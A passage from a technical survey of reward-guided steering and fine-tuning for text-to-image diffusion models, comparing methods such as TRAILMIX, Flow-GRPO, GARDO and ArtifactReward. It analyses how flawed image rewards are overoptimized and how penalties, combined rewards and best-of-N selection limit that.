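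Kim and colleagues instead make the sampler random, as Flow-GRPO does, and then change the path between noise and image to make the candidates more varied. A flow model's straight path and a diffusion model's curved path pass through the same signal-to-noise ratios at different times. The sampler can therefore follow the diffusion path without retraining, by rescaling the latent and running the network at the time when the straight path has the same signal-to-noise ratio. At most times, the latent is noisier on the diffusion path, so the candidates drawn from it differ more.

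They also changed how the method divides network runs among steps. SVDD tries the same number of candidates at every step, but the number needed to find an improvement varies widely. In "rollover budget forcing", the sampler tries candidates until one scores higher than the current state, then saves the unused network runs for later steps. If none scores higher before the step's attempts run out, it takes the best candidate.

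Kim and colleagues tested these changes on FLUX with 500 network runs per image, enough for ten steps with 50 candidates each. On 121 complex prompts, they used VQAScore as the reward and checked the results with a different vision-language model. Random sampling raised the reward for every particle method, and the diffusion path raised both the reward and the independent model's score. The particle methods also scored higher than the best of 50 ordinary images. On 100 prompts that specified object counts, the particle methods produced the right counts four to six times as often as the unsteered model, which made one image with 10 network runs. Both the reward and the accuracy measure in this test relied on detected object counts.

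The advantage over best-of-N is clearer here than in the SDXL experiments. The larger budget may explain part of this. Kim and colleagues also point out that a flow model's straighter paths make its predicted clean image much sharper at intermediate steps, so the early scores are more reliable.

### Short lookaheads and adaptive strength

Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, TRAILMIX, addresses the blurred predictions differently. It follows the steps of Feynman-Kac steering, but at each checkpoint it runs a few coarse denoising steps from every particle to get a rough preview of the finished image. It scores these previews, discards them, and continues from the original states. A preview shows one possible outcome instead of an average of many, so objects and their positions are easier to recognize.

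TRAILMIX also adjusts λ to the prompt. The user sets a target for the average score, and the program finds the smallest λ at which the weighted average of the particles' scores reaches it. The four current scores in the earlier table have an unweighted average of 0.5. If they came from the first checkpoint, a target of 0.7 would require a λ of about 2.6, while a target of 0.5 would require no steering. At later checkpoints, the weights also account for the selection already made, so the same advantage doesn't count twice.

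Gourabathina and colleagues compared these methods on SDXL with 100 denoising steps and ImageReward as the reward in every case. They used RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual objects and combinations. GPT-4o graded the images, and the researchers converted its grades to a 0–100 scale.

| Method | GenEval | RareBench, several objects | Network runs | Reward scores computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
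| One image | 0.540 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.630 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| SVDD, 4 candidates | 0.562 | 58.3 | 794 | 396 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.614 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| Diffusion tree search | 0.634 | 60.6 | 916 | 5 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 0.694 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.692 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |

None of the three older methods clearly beat best-of-4. SVDD scored barely higher on GenEval than generating a single image, as we might expect when its candidates are nearly identical. It also had only four candidates, fewer than Li and colleagues recommend. Tree search finished about five images per prompt, which gives it few rewards to learn from, so this test is weak evidence of how well it works with a large budget.

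TRAILMIX matched best-of-8 on GenEval with 42% fewer network runs and did better on rare combinations. With two particles, it scored lower on GenEval than both best-of-2 and Feynman-Kac steering, but it beat both methods at every particle count tested from 4 to 64. It did about as well with 16 particles as they did with 64. The method's inventors ran these tests on older models, but they used graders separate from the reward.

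### Guidance from pairs of opposite noise

Another problem with repeated resampling is that each round adds some random error, and these errors can build up because the surviving particles share ancestors. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the final error is proportional to the number of resampling rounds divided by the number of particles. Doubling the number of rounds then requires twice as many particles for the same accuracy. The example resamples at every step, so the problem should be milder for image methods that resample only a few times.

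Their alternative gets the effect of a gradient without computing one, by comparing two candidates at each step. The sampler draws noise z and considers both adding and subtracting it. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the estimated exponentiated values of the two resulting states, it adds the noise with probability H⁺ / (H⁺ + H⁻) and otherwise subtracts it. With values of 3 and 1, it adds the noise 75% of the time, so the average move is half of z in the better direction. Averaged over many noise vectors, and for small steps, this equals a push along the gradient of log H.

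The estimated values are imperfect, so the method also corrects whole images. It generates complete images independently and computes a weight R for each from the values it has already estimated. It starts with the first image and goes through the others in turn, replacing the current image with the next one with probability min(1, R_new / R_current). Since the images share no ancestors, the errors don't accumulate as they do with resampling. Under certain smoothness conditions, the number of images needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of steps.

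The evidence on images is limited. On 40 two-object prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method reached an average ImageReward of 0.83, compared with 0.35 for Feynman-Kac steering and 0.01 for SVDD. But it used two candidates at every step and generated 11 complete images for each one it returned, while the other methods used four particles or candidates. It would be fairer to compare it with the best of at least 11 images generated without steering. The method's score also dropped to 0.34 with four candidates per step instead of two, although more candidates should make it more accurate. So 40 prompts may be too few to rank these methods.

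## What fine-tuning does with a flawed reward

Fine-tuning can raise a model's reward while making its images worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the damage appears in every image the model generates afterwards. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a reward as hackable if some model that maximizes it does worse than the base model by the standard that matters. Researchers also use "reward hacking" more loosely, for a model that improves on one score while others fall, though such a model may still be better overall than the base model.

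### Early signs in DDPO

In the first DDPO experiments, Black and colleagues optimized the LAION aesthetic score, and realistic animals gradually turned into artistic drawings, as we might expect given that the predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artwork. Rewarding small files made the model remove backgrounds and smooth whatever was left, while rewarding large files made it add sharp edges and high-frequency noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. File size can be measured exactly, so even an accurate reward function can ruin images if it measures something people don't want.

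When the reward came from LLaVA's descriptions, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although no one had optimized for that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations, of which only the second would involve a flaw in the reward. Pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess may usually be cartoons in the original training data, or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily.

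A clearer flaw appeared with prompts that requested a certain number of animals. The model learned to draw garbled lettering that resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals. The lettering influenced LLaVA's descriptions, so the reward rose anyway. Black and colleagues left overoptimization for future work.

### Training without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by running Flow-GRPO with and without its KL penalty. The second column below gives the score that each model trained on, and the other columns give scores on general prompts. DeQA is a vision-language model that grades visible distortions and damaged textures.

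| Training reward | Training score | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Lettering, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
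| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The GenEval training score is 0.95 either way, so someone who looked only at the reward wouldn't notice that DeQA had dropped by almost a third. Damage to the rest of the picture doesn't lower this reward as long as the object detector behind it still recognizes the objects.

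Fine-tuning for one skill can also damage others. When He et al. trained the same base model on lettering without a penalty, its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

When PickScore was the reward and training had no penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The theory predicts this kind of collapse without a penalty. Every other score in the table stayed the same or rose. Each score in the table is computed on one image at a time, so none of them can detect the collapse.

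### Four reward setups and a common failure

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared how different kinds of reward fail. They trained a generator called Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four setups:

- HPSv2;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector;
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
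- HPSv2 and the detector together.

Each setup raised the score it was meant to raise but usually lowered others. Training on HPSv2 also raised the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the vision-language scorer lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently in any of the runs. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

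The images reflected what each reward measures. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated colors, even when combined with the detector. The detector and the vision-language scorer led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. But all four setups produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, so it generates an image token by token instead of by denoising. A diffusion model trained on the same rewards might deteriorate at a different speed or in a different way, so the training curves are only indirect evidence about diffusion models.

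### Whether rewards can detect malformed objects

Hong and colleagues then tested the reward functions in isolation. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one defective image for the same prompt, and checked which image scored higher, counting a tie as half. This test doesn't involve training a generator, so it applies more directly to diffusion models, although their typical defects may differ from those in the pairs.

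| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| Vision-language scorer | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80 |

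With 202 pairs, the standard error around 50% is about 3.5 points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic score was higher for the defective image more often than chance would explain. When the detector's two scores differed, the clean image usually got the better score, but the scores were equal for 71% of the pairs, and a tie doesn't steer training away from the defect.

In the Flow-GRPO experiment, the drop in DeQA score from 4.07 to 2.77 is good evidence that the images were distorted. The score of 4.01 with the KL penalty is much weaker evidence that the objects in the images were well formed, because DeQA can't reliably detect malformed objects.

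One pair of images shows how such errors enter training. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the defective one 0.290. If these were the only two images in a GRPO group, the defective one would get an advantage of 1 and the clean one −1, so training would reinforce the defect. The vision-language scorer also scored the defective image higher, at 1.00 versus 0.60, while the detector gave both 0.9.

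### Adding a reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward. They ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the handbag pair, the clean image scored 0.79 and the defective one 0.44. Adding these scores to HPSv2's would give the clean image a total of 1.02 and the defective one 0.73.

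Hong and colleagues used about 200 labeled images to improve the wording of the question they gave the vision-language model, without retraining the model itself. In each round, an automatic procedure finds images that the model misjudged, generates explanations of the errors, and uses them to rewrite the question. It then keeps the versions that lead the model to assign the highest probability to the correct answers. One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 202 test pairs separate from the images used in this process, so the 80% accuracy may be an overestimate.

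The more important test is whether it improves training. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to their four setups and to T2I-R1, an existing method that already combines four rewards, including HPSv2 and an object detector. GPT-4o then graded the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. These are its grades for realism, for Janus-Pro models with 1 and 7 billion parameters:

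| Training reward | 1B, reward alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, reward alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Vision-language scorer | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

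Realism improved in every case and the match with the prompt improved in nearly all of them, but the aesthetics grade usually fell. For the 1B model trained on HPSv2, it dropped from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less saturated colors. On a second benchmark, judged by two fine-tuned language models, the total score also rose in every setup, but by much less.

The table also shows that the original rewards did not always make the images worse. After training on any of them, the 1B model got higher grades for realism, aesthetics and matching the prompt, so by the strict definition GPT-4o's grades show no hacking there. The case for hacking is clearer for the 7B model trained on HPSv2, which started out better. Its aesthetics grade rose, but its realism fell below the original model's and its overall WISE score fell from 0.469 to 0.451.

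ArtifactReward is also a proxy, and it chose the defective image in 39 of the 202 pairs. A generator trained on it for long enough could learn to produce defects that this vision-language model misses.

### The price of a KL penalty

A KL penalty works even if nobody has identified the flaw in the reward, because it discourages any move away from the original model. It therefore slows useful changes as well as harmful ones, which is its main disadvantage.

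Liu and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.04 for GenEval and lettering and to 0.01 for PickScore. With the penalty, the reward rose more slowly at first but eventually matched that of the models trained without it. They stress that stopping an unpenalized run early doesn't have the same effect. Reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts despite the penalty.

He and colleagues measured the cost at a fixed number of training steps. After 2,000 steps on GenEval, a model with β = 0.01 reached 0.81, compared with 0.95 without a penalty. After 600 steps on lettering, the scores were 0.86 and 0.93. In a separate experiment, they trained models to draw one to nine objects and tested them on ten:

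| Method | Accuracy on the training task | Accuracy on ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

If the reference model stays fixed during training, the penalty for moving away from it grows with the squared distance, while GRPO keeps rescaling its advantages to about the same size. The penalty can eventually outweigh the reward and stall training.

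A penalty doesn't always slow training, however. When Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2 [klein] on several rewards, a mild penalty with β = 0.001 limited an early surge in PickScore and HPSv2. The final score for following complex prompts was higher than without a penalty, and no other reward ended lower. The penalty seems to have helped the model improve on the harder reward by keeping the easier ones from dominating early in training.

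### Penalizing only suspicious images

He and colleagues' method, GARDO, tries to keep the protection of a KL penalty without its drawbacks by applying the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspiciously high. For each image, the program computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Suppose the training reward measures lettering. An image that beats 95% of the batch on lettering but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 and is probably penalized. If it beats 85% and 95% on the other two, it gets 0.05 and probably isn't penalized. In their experiments, penalizing only the images with the highest results, about 10% of the total, was enough.

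GARDO also resets the reference model to the current one when the two drift too far apart, or after a set number of steps. This keeps the penalty from stalling training but weakens the protection. If we make the reward-tilted distribution the new reference and train to the optimum again, we get p(x) · exp(2λ r(x)), so each reset adds another λ to the total reward strength. In the earlier example with 1% defective images, one round at λ = 1 makes the images better for users on average, but a second round makes them worse than with no training. After several resets, the method depends heavily on how well it identifies the suspicious images.

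A third component rewards diversity. GARDO converts each image into a vector of visual features and measures the distance from that vector to its nearest neighbor in the group. It then multiplies the image's advantage by this distance, but only if the advantage is positive, so an unusual image with a low reward gains nothing. GARDO also stops dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division can magnify errors in the reward.

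The results below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of GenEval training. Diversity is the average distance between the feature vectors of images from the same group.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
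| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO trained as fast as the model without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. Its diversity term improved diversity and every measure of quality in the table. On its own, removing the division by the standard deviation helped much less, raising HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91. GARDO's HPSv3 score is still lower than the original model's, so the method reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Of the fine-tuned models, the one with the ordinary penalty has the best HPSv3 score and the lowest GenEval score. With more training, it might have caught up on GenEval, as Liu and colleagues' models did.

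He and colleagues also report gains on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but the method uses both to choose which images to penalize, so they aren't independent checks. The aesthetic score is also poor at detecting malformed objects, with 42% accuracy on the artifact pairs. ImageReward is better but still got almost a third of them wrong.

### Training on several rewards at once

A combined reward makes hacking harder because an image that exploits one component may lose points on another. This works only if at least one component penalizes the defect. HPSv2 and the object detector have very different strengths, but neither reliably penalizes malformed objects, so Hong and colleagues still found them after training on both. T2I-R1 improved with ArtifactReward, which suggests that even four rewards can share a weakness.

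Ping and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] with one reward and with four. The single reward came from GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval. For the other runs, they added CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 with equal weights. In both settings, they compared Flow-GRPO, their own Flow-DPPO, and GRPO-Guard, which corrects the downward skew of the importance ratios before clipping them. The last two columns are averages over a separate set of general prompts.

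| Method | Rewards | GenEval 2 | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| Flow-GRPO | one | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| Flow-GRPO | four | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.357 |
| GRPO-Guard | one | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| GRPO-Guard | four | 49.0 | 21.99 | 0.349 |
| Flow-DPPO | one | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 |
| Flow-DPPO | four | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.368 |

The extra rewards raised PickScore and HPSv2 with every algorithm, but GenEval 2 scores fell by 27 points for Flow-DPPO and 38 for Flow-GRPO. The four-reward runs trained on PickScore and HPSv2, so their higher scores on these two metrics show that the gains carry over to new prompts but don't prove that the images are better.

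In the single-reward runs, the three algorithms reached similar scores on GenEval 2 but had very different effects on general prompts. GRPO-Guard's preference scores ended well below the original model's, while Flow-GRPO's and Flow-DPPO's ended higher. During training, preference scores rose at first with all the methods and then declined, though less with Flow-DPPO. Flow-DPPO's model also stayed much closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.00017, compared with 0.00077 for Flow-GRPO and 0.00107 for GRPO-Guard. With a different random sampler, however, Flow-DPPO's single-reward model moved further from the original than the one trained with ratio clipping.

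He and colleagues tried a different mixture without a KL penalty, with 80% of the weight on lettering and 10% each on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Lettering improved much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the same two scorers only to decide where to apply its penalty. Both experiments suggest that extra rewards slow progress on the main task. Flow-GRPO's earlier skills also declined when other researchers added rewards one after another. The loss may be worthwhile if users care about all the rewards, but it is a serious drawback if the extra rewards are there only to prevent hacking.

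### Flattening the reward

Following a reward's gradient can raise the score through tiny pixel changes that don't improve the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, attribute this to places where the reward is very sensitive to small changes in the image. They measure this sensitivity as sharpness, the average of

r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

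For small ρ, this is approximately ρ times the length of the reward's gradient. Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67, so the images tended to score worse on both when the reward was sharper. This doesn't establish that sharpness caused the decline, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

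Their remedy is to optimize the lowest reward within a distance ρ of each image instead of the reward of the image itself. Suppose the reward has a broad hill of height 1 with a spike of height 2 on top. If the spike is narrower than ρ, every point on it is within ρ of a point off the spike. The lowest nearby reward is then about 1, so climbing the spike gains nothing. The broad hill hardly changes, because its reward varies little over a distance of ρ.

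Finding the true minimum would take too long, so each update uses an approximation:

1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of its reward.
2. Move the image a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Move the generator's weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
4. Compute the gradient again with these changes in place, and use it to update the original weights.

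The reward model itself stays the same. Both changes helped on their own in most tests, and together they worked best. The second gradient calculation adds to the cost of each update. These are results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from HPSv2's test set, with HPSv2 as the training reward:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 |
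| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 |

AlignProp without flattening showed mild reward hacking, since HPSv2.1 rose while PickScore fell below the original model's score. Flattening reversed the drop in PickScore and raised HPSv2.1 much further. But AlignProp alone had barely improved its training reward, so flattening may have helped mainly by fixing a run that was performing poorly. ReFL without flattening beat the flattened versions of both other methods, so the choice of training method mattered more here than flattening.

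The improvement was smaller on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL's PickScore was 22.37 without flattening and 22.41 with it, compared with 22.40 for the original model. On FLUX.1-dev, it was 22.57 without flattening and 22.64 with it. People preferred the images from flattened training, but only 17 took part in the comparison, and Kim and Sim describe the result as supporting evidence only. PickScore may also share some of HPSv2's errors, so it isn't a fully independent check.

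### Whether policy gradients resist hacking better

According to Hong and colleagues, Yinan Zhang, Eric Tzeng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that ReFL and DRaFT are easier to hack than reinforcement learning because they use the reward's gradient directly. There is good reason to expect this for tiny pixel patterns, because the gradient immediately gives the direction that raises the score fastest, while a policy gradient has to find it by trying random noise. A random vector with 16,384 numbers, the size of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent, typically has only about 1/128 of its length along any one chosen direction. Reinforcement learning can still find the gradient's direction by averaging over many images, but it takes much longer.

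The argument is weaker for larger flaws. If many of the model's ordinary images have malformed hands and the reward function doesn't penalize them, random sampling will produce plenty of examples to reinforce. Policy gradients also work with rewards that have no gradient, such as object counts, so they can exploit errors in those rewards too. Flow-GRPO's damaged images and the collapse of Janus-Pro under HPSv2 both came from policy gradients.

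In theory, the difference should disappear if both kinds of method aim at the same reward-tilted distribution and reach it. A policy gradient may therefore seem safer only because it optimizes more slowly. Testing this would require people to judge images from both kinds of method at the same distance from the base model. Kim and Sim tested only methods that use reward gradients. The one direct comparison with human judges described earlier favored the reward-gradient method. Crowd workers strongly preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's after training on HPSv2, but the comparison didn't match the two models' rewards or their distance from the base model.

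## What steering does with a flawed reward

Steering leaves the weights alone, so a flawed reward affects only the images generated with it. Those images can still get worse as their scores rise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, named this verifier hacking, since work on search usually calls the reward function a verifier. (Their lead author, Nanye Ma, is not the Ma of *HPSv3*.)

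### Searching with four verifiers

Ma and colleagues searched for good starting noise for FLUX.1-dev, which needs 30 network runs to make an image. Each search used 2,880 runs, enough for 96 images. They compared three algorithms:

- Random search is best-of-N with a new name.
- Zero-order search generates images from a few noise vectors close to the current one, moves to the vector whose image scores best, and repeats.
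- Search over paths denoises a few images partway, adds different noise to several copies of each, and denoises the copies slightly further than before. It keeps the copies whose predicted clean images score best, and repeats until the images are finished.

The verifiers were the LAION aesthetic score, CLIPScore, ImageReward and an ensemble of the three. The ensemble ranks the candidates on each score and picks the one with the best average rank, because the raw scores have different scales. The test used the 200 varied prompts of DrawBench, with one image for each. As an outside check, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the images from 0 to 100. These are the results for random search:

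| Verifier | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching on either the aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other. Ma and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor often gives high scores to stylized images that depart from the prompt, while CLIP gives high scores to images that match it closely, even if they are less attractive. ImageReward was trained on judgments of both attractiveness and match to the prompt, and searching on it lowered none of the scores.

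The damage was clearer on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether images match their prompts. Using the aesthetic verifier to choose from 64 images lowered texture accuracy to 0.583, from 0.629 without any search. ImageReward raised it to 0.736. Part of that gain may arise because ImageReward is built on BLIP and the benchmark grades textures with a version of BLIP. But ImageReward also improved the scores for positions (from 0.243 to 0.315) and counts (from 0.617 to 0.679), which the benchmark grades with an object detector.

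The ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories of this benchmark, probably because the ensemble includes the aesthetic score. But the ensemble had earned the highest grade on DrawBench, so the best verifier depends on whether users want accuracy or general appeal.

### What the grader can show

The grade combines five aspects, and Ma and colleagues also report them separately for a search over 64 images with the ensemble:

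| Aspect | No search | 64 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to the prompt | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Originality | 67.6 | 75.4 |
| Visual quality | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Internal consistency | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Emotional resonance | 74.0 | 79.3 |

Almost three quarters of the improvement came from originality and emotional resonance. Visual quality and consistency, the scores most likely to fall if objects were malformed, were already close to the maximum and hardly changed. Either the search didn't add malformed objects or the grader failed to detect them. Ma and colleagues argue that the grader is a good substitute for human preferences, but they didn't check its grades against people's. The grader is also a 2024 model, and even newer models often misjudge pairs of images that people find easy to compare.

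Searching with only the aesthetic score raised the grade, even though it made images less accurate on T2I-CompBench. A higher grade is therefore weak evidence that a search has avoided verifier hacking.

### Losing variety

Verifier hacking can also damage a set of images without making any single image worse. Ma and colleagues first saw this with a smaller generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by class. They selected images by how confidently a classifier recognized the requested class. As the search grew, individual images looked more realistic, but the set covered less of the variety in real photographs. FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, improved at first and then got worse.

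Zero-order search and search over paths reduced this problem because their results stay close to randomly drawn noise. This protection depended on small steps, and when zero-order search took larger ones, FID began to worsen after about 1,000 network runs.

### How much protection selection gives

Ma and colleagues argue that search is still safer than fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues had found that long fine-tuning on the aesthetic score or CLIP could make a model produce only one kind of high-scoring image. Search doesn't change what the network has learned, so the selected images "remain within the learned data distribution" and only shift towards what the verifier scores highly. In the DrawBench test, the competing score fell by only 2 to 3%.

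It is true that best-of-N returns only images that the base model made. But the base model also makes some bad images, and a flawed reward can pick them out. Take the earlier example again, with 90% ordinary images (reward 0), 9% good ones (1) and 1% defective ones (2). The best of N is defective if any of the N images is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^N. It is good if none is defective and at least one is good, which has a probability of 0.99^N − 0.90^N. The last column values images as before, at +1 for a good one and −1 for a defective one:

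| N | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Defective (%) | Average reward | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 66 | 30 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 19 | 67 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 52 | 47 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0 | 8 | 92 | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The average value peaks at N = 17. From N = 62 on, users would be better off with a single unselected image, although the average reward keeps rising.

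Best-of-N still does much better here than the reward-tilted distribution, whose average value never exceeded 0.14. One reason is that best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so it treats the defective image the same whether it scores 2 or 200, whereas tilting favors the image more as its score increases.

Best-of-N also can't make any image more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the defect occurred once in 100,000 images, it would appear in less than 0.1% of best-of-96 results. At λ = 5.7, the same defect would be as common in the reward-tilted distribution as an ordinary image. Best-of-N protects against the defect because of this limit. Staying within the base model's distribution isn't enough, because the reward-tilted distribution also contains only images that the base model can make.

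The limit gives less protection when the generator already produces more defective images. Suppose we fine-tune the model in the example to the reward-tilted distribution at λ = 1, which raises the share of defective images from 1% to 6%. Best-of-16 with the same reward then returns a defective image 63% of the time instead of 15%.

Ma and colleagues tested search on a version of SDXL fine-tuned with DPO. The search optimized an ensemble of the aesthetic score, CLIPScore and PickScore, and all three rose. Because the test used the same three scores to measure the results, it couldn't reveal errors that the scores share.

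### The turning point in N

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is often one that the reward function overrates. They prove that if true quality is a function of the proxy reward, as in the example above, then average true quality can switch between rising and falling at most once as N grows.

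Each additional image also raises the best score by less as N grows. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts. The average best score grew roughly with the logarithm of N for ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score. Each doubling of N therefore adds about the same amount to the score, while almost doubling the chance that the images include a given rare error.

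The generator Infinity isn't a diffusion model, but the same kind of reward hacking appeared with it. Searching on the aesthetic score raised that score from 6.06 to 7.75 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67. As before, searching on ImageReward lowered neither of the other two scores.

### Selection at every step

The limit of N applies to a single choice among finished images. SVDD chooses among several candidates at every denoising step, and each choice can multiply the probability of a path by up to the number of candidates. With four candidates at each of 100 steps, the limit is 4¹⁰⁰, which is too high to offer practical protection against a flawed reward.

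In Singhal and colleagues' experiment with toxic text, choosing one of eight finished outputs could have produced toxic text at most 15.2% of the time, but Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles produced it 48.3% of the time. Toxic text was the rare output they wanted, but steering can also bring out rare outputs that a reward mistakenly scores highly.

### Gradients and optimized noise

Gradient guidance pushes the image towards a higher score at every step, rather than selecting from the base model's images. It can push the image into states that the base model would almost never reach. The generator has little training on such states, and the reward model has little on the resulting images, so both become less reliable.

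Noise optimization also lacks this protection, since it can find noise that random sampling would almost never draw. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on images from Tang and colleagues' method. When the reward was the aesthetic score, a prompt for a fly produced a high-scoring image with no fly. Rewarding darkness made images almost completely black and lost the white cat the prompt asked for. Rewarding small files left the image nearly blank.

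Tang and colleagues had added a penalty to keep the noise statistically normal. Zhai and colleagues argue that a constraint on the noise can't solve the problem, because tiny changes in noise can produce very different images. Their method, MIRA, instead penalizes an estimate of how far the image distribution has moved:

Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

Here z₀ is the original noise, z is the optimized noise, and s is the direction in which the network would change the noisy image to make it more plausible. The sum stands in for a KL divergence but, unlike one, can be negative. Zhai and colleagues leave open how closely it tracks the real divergence.

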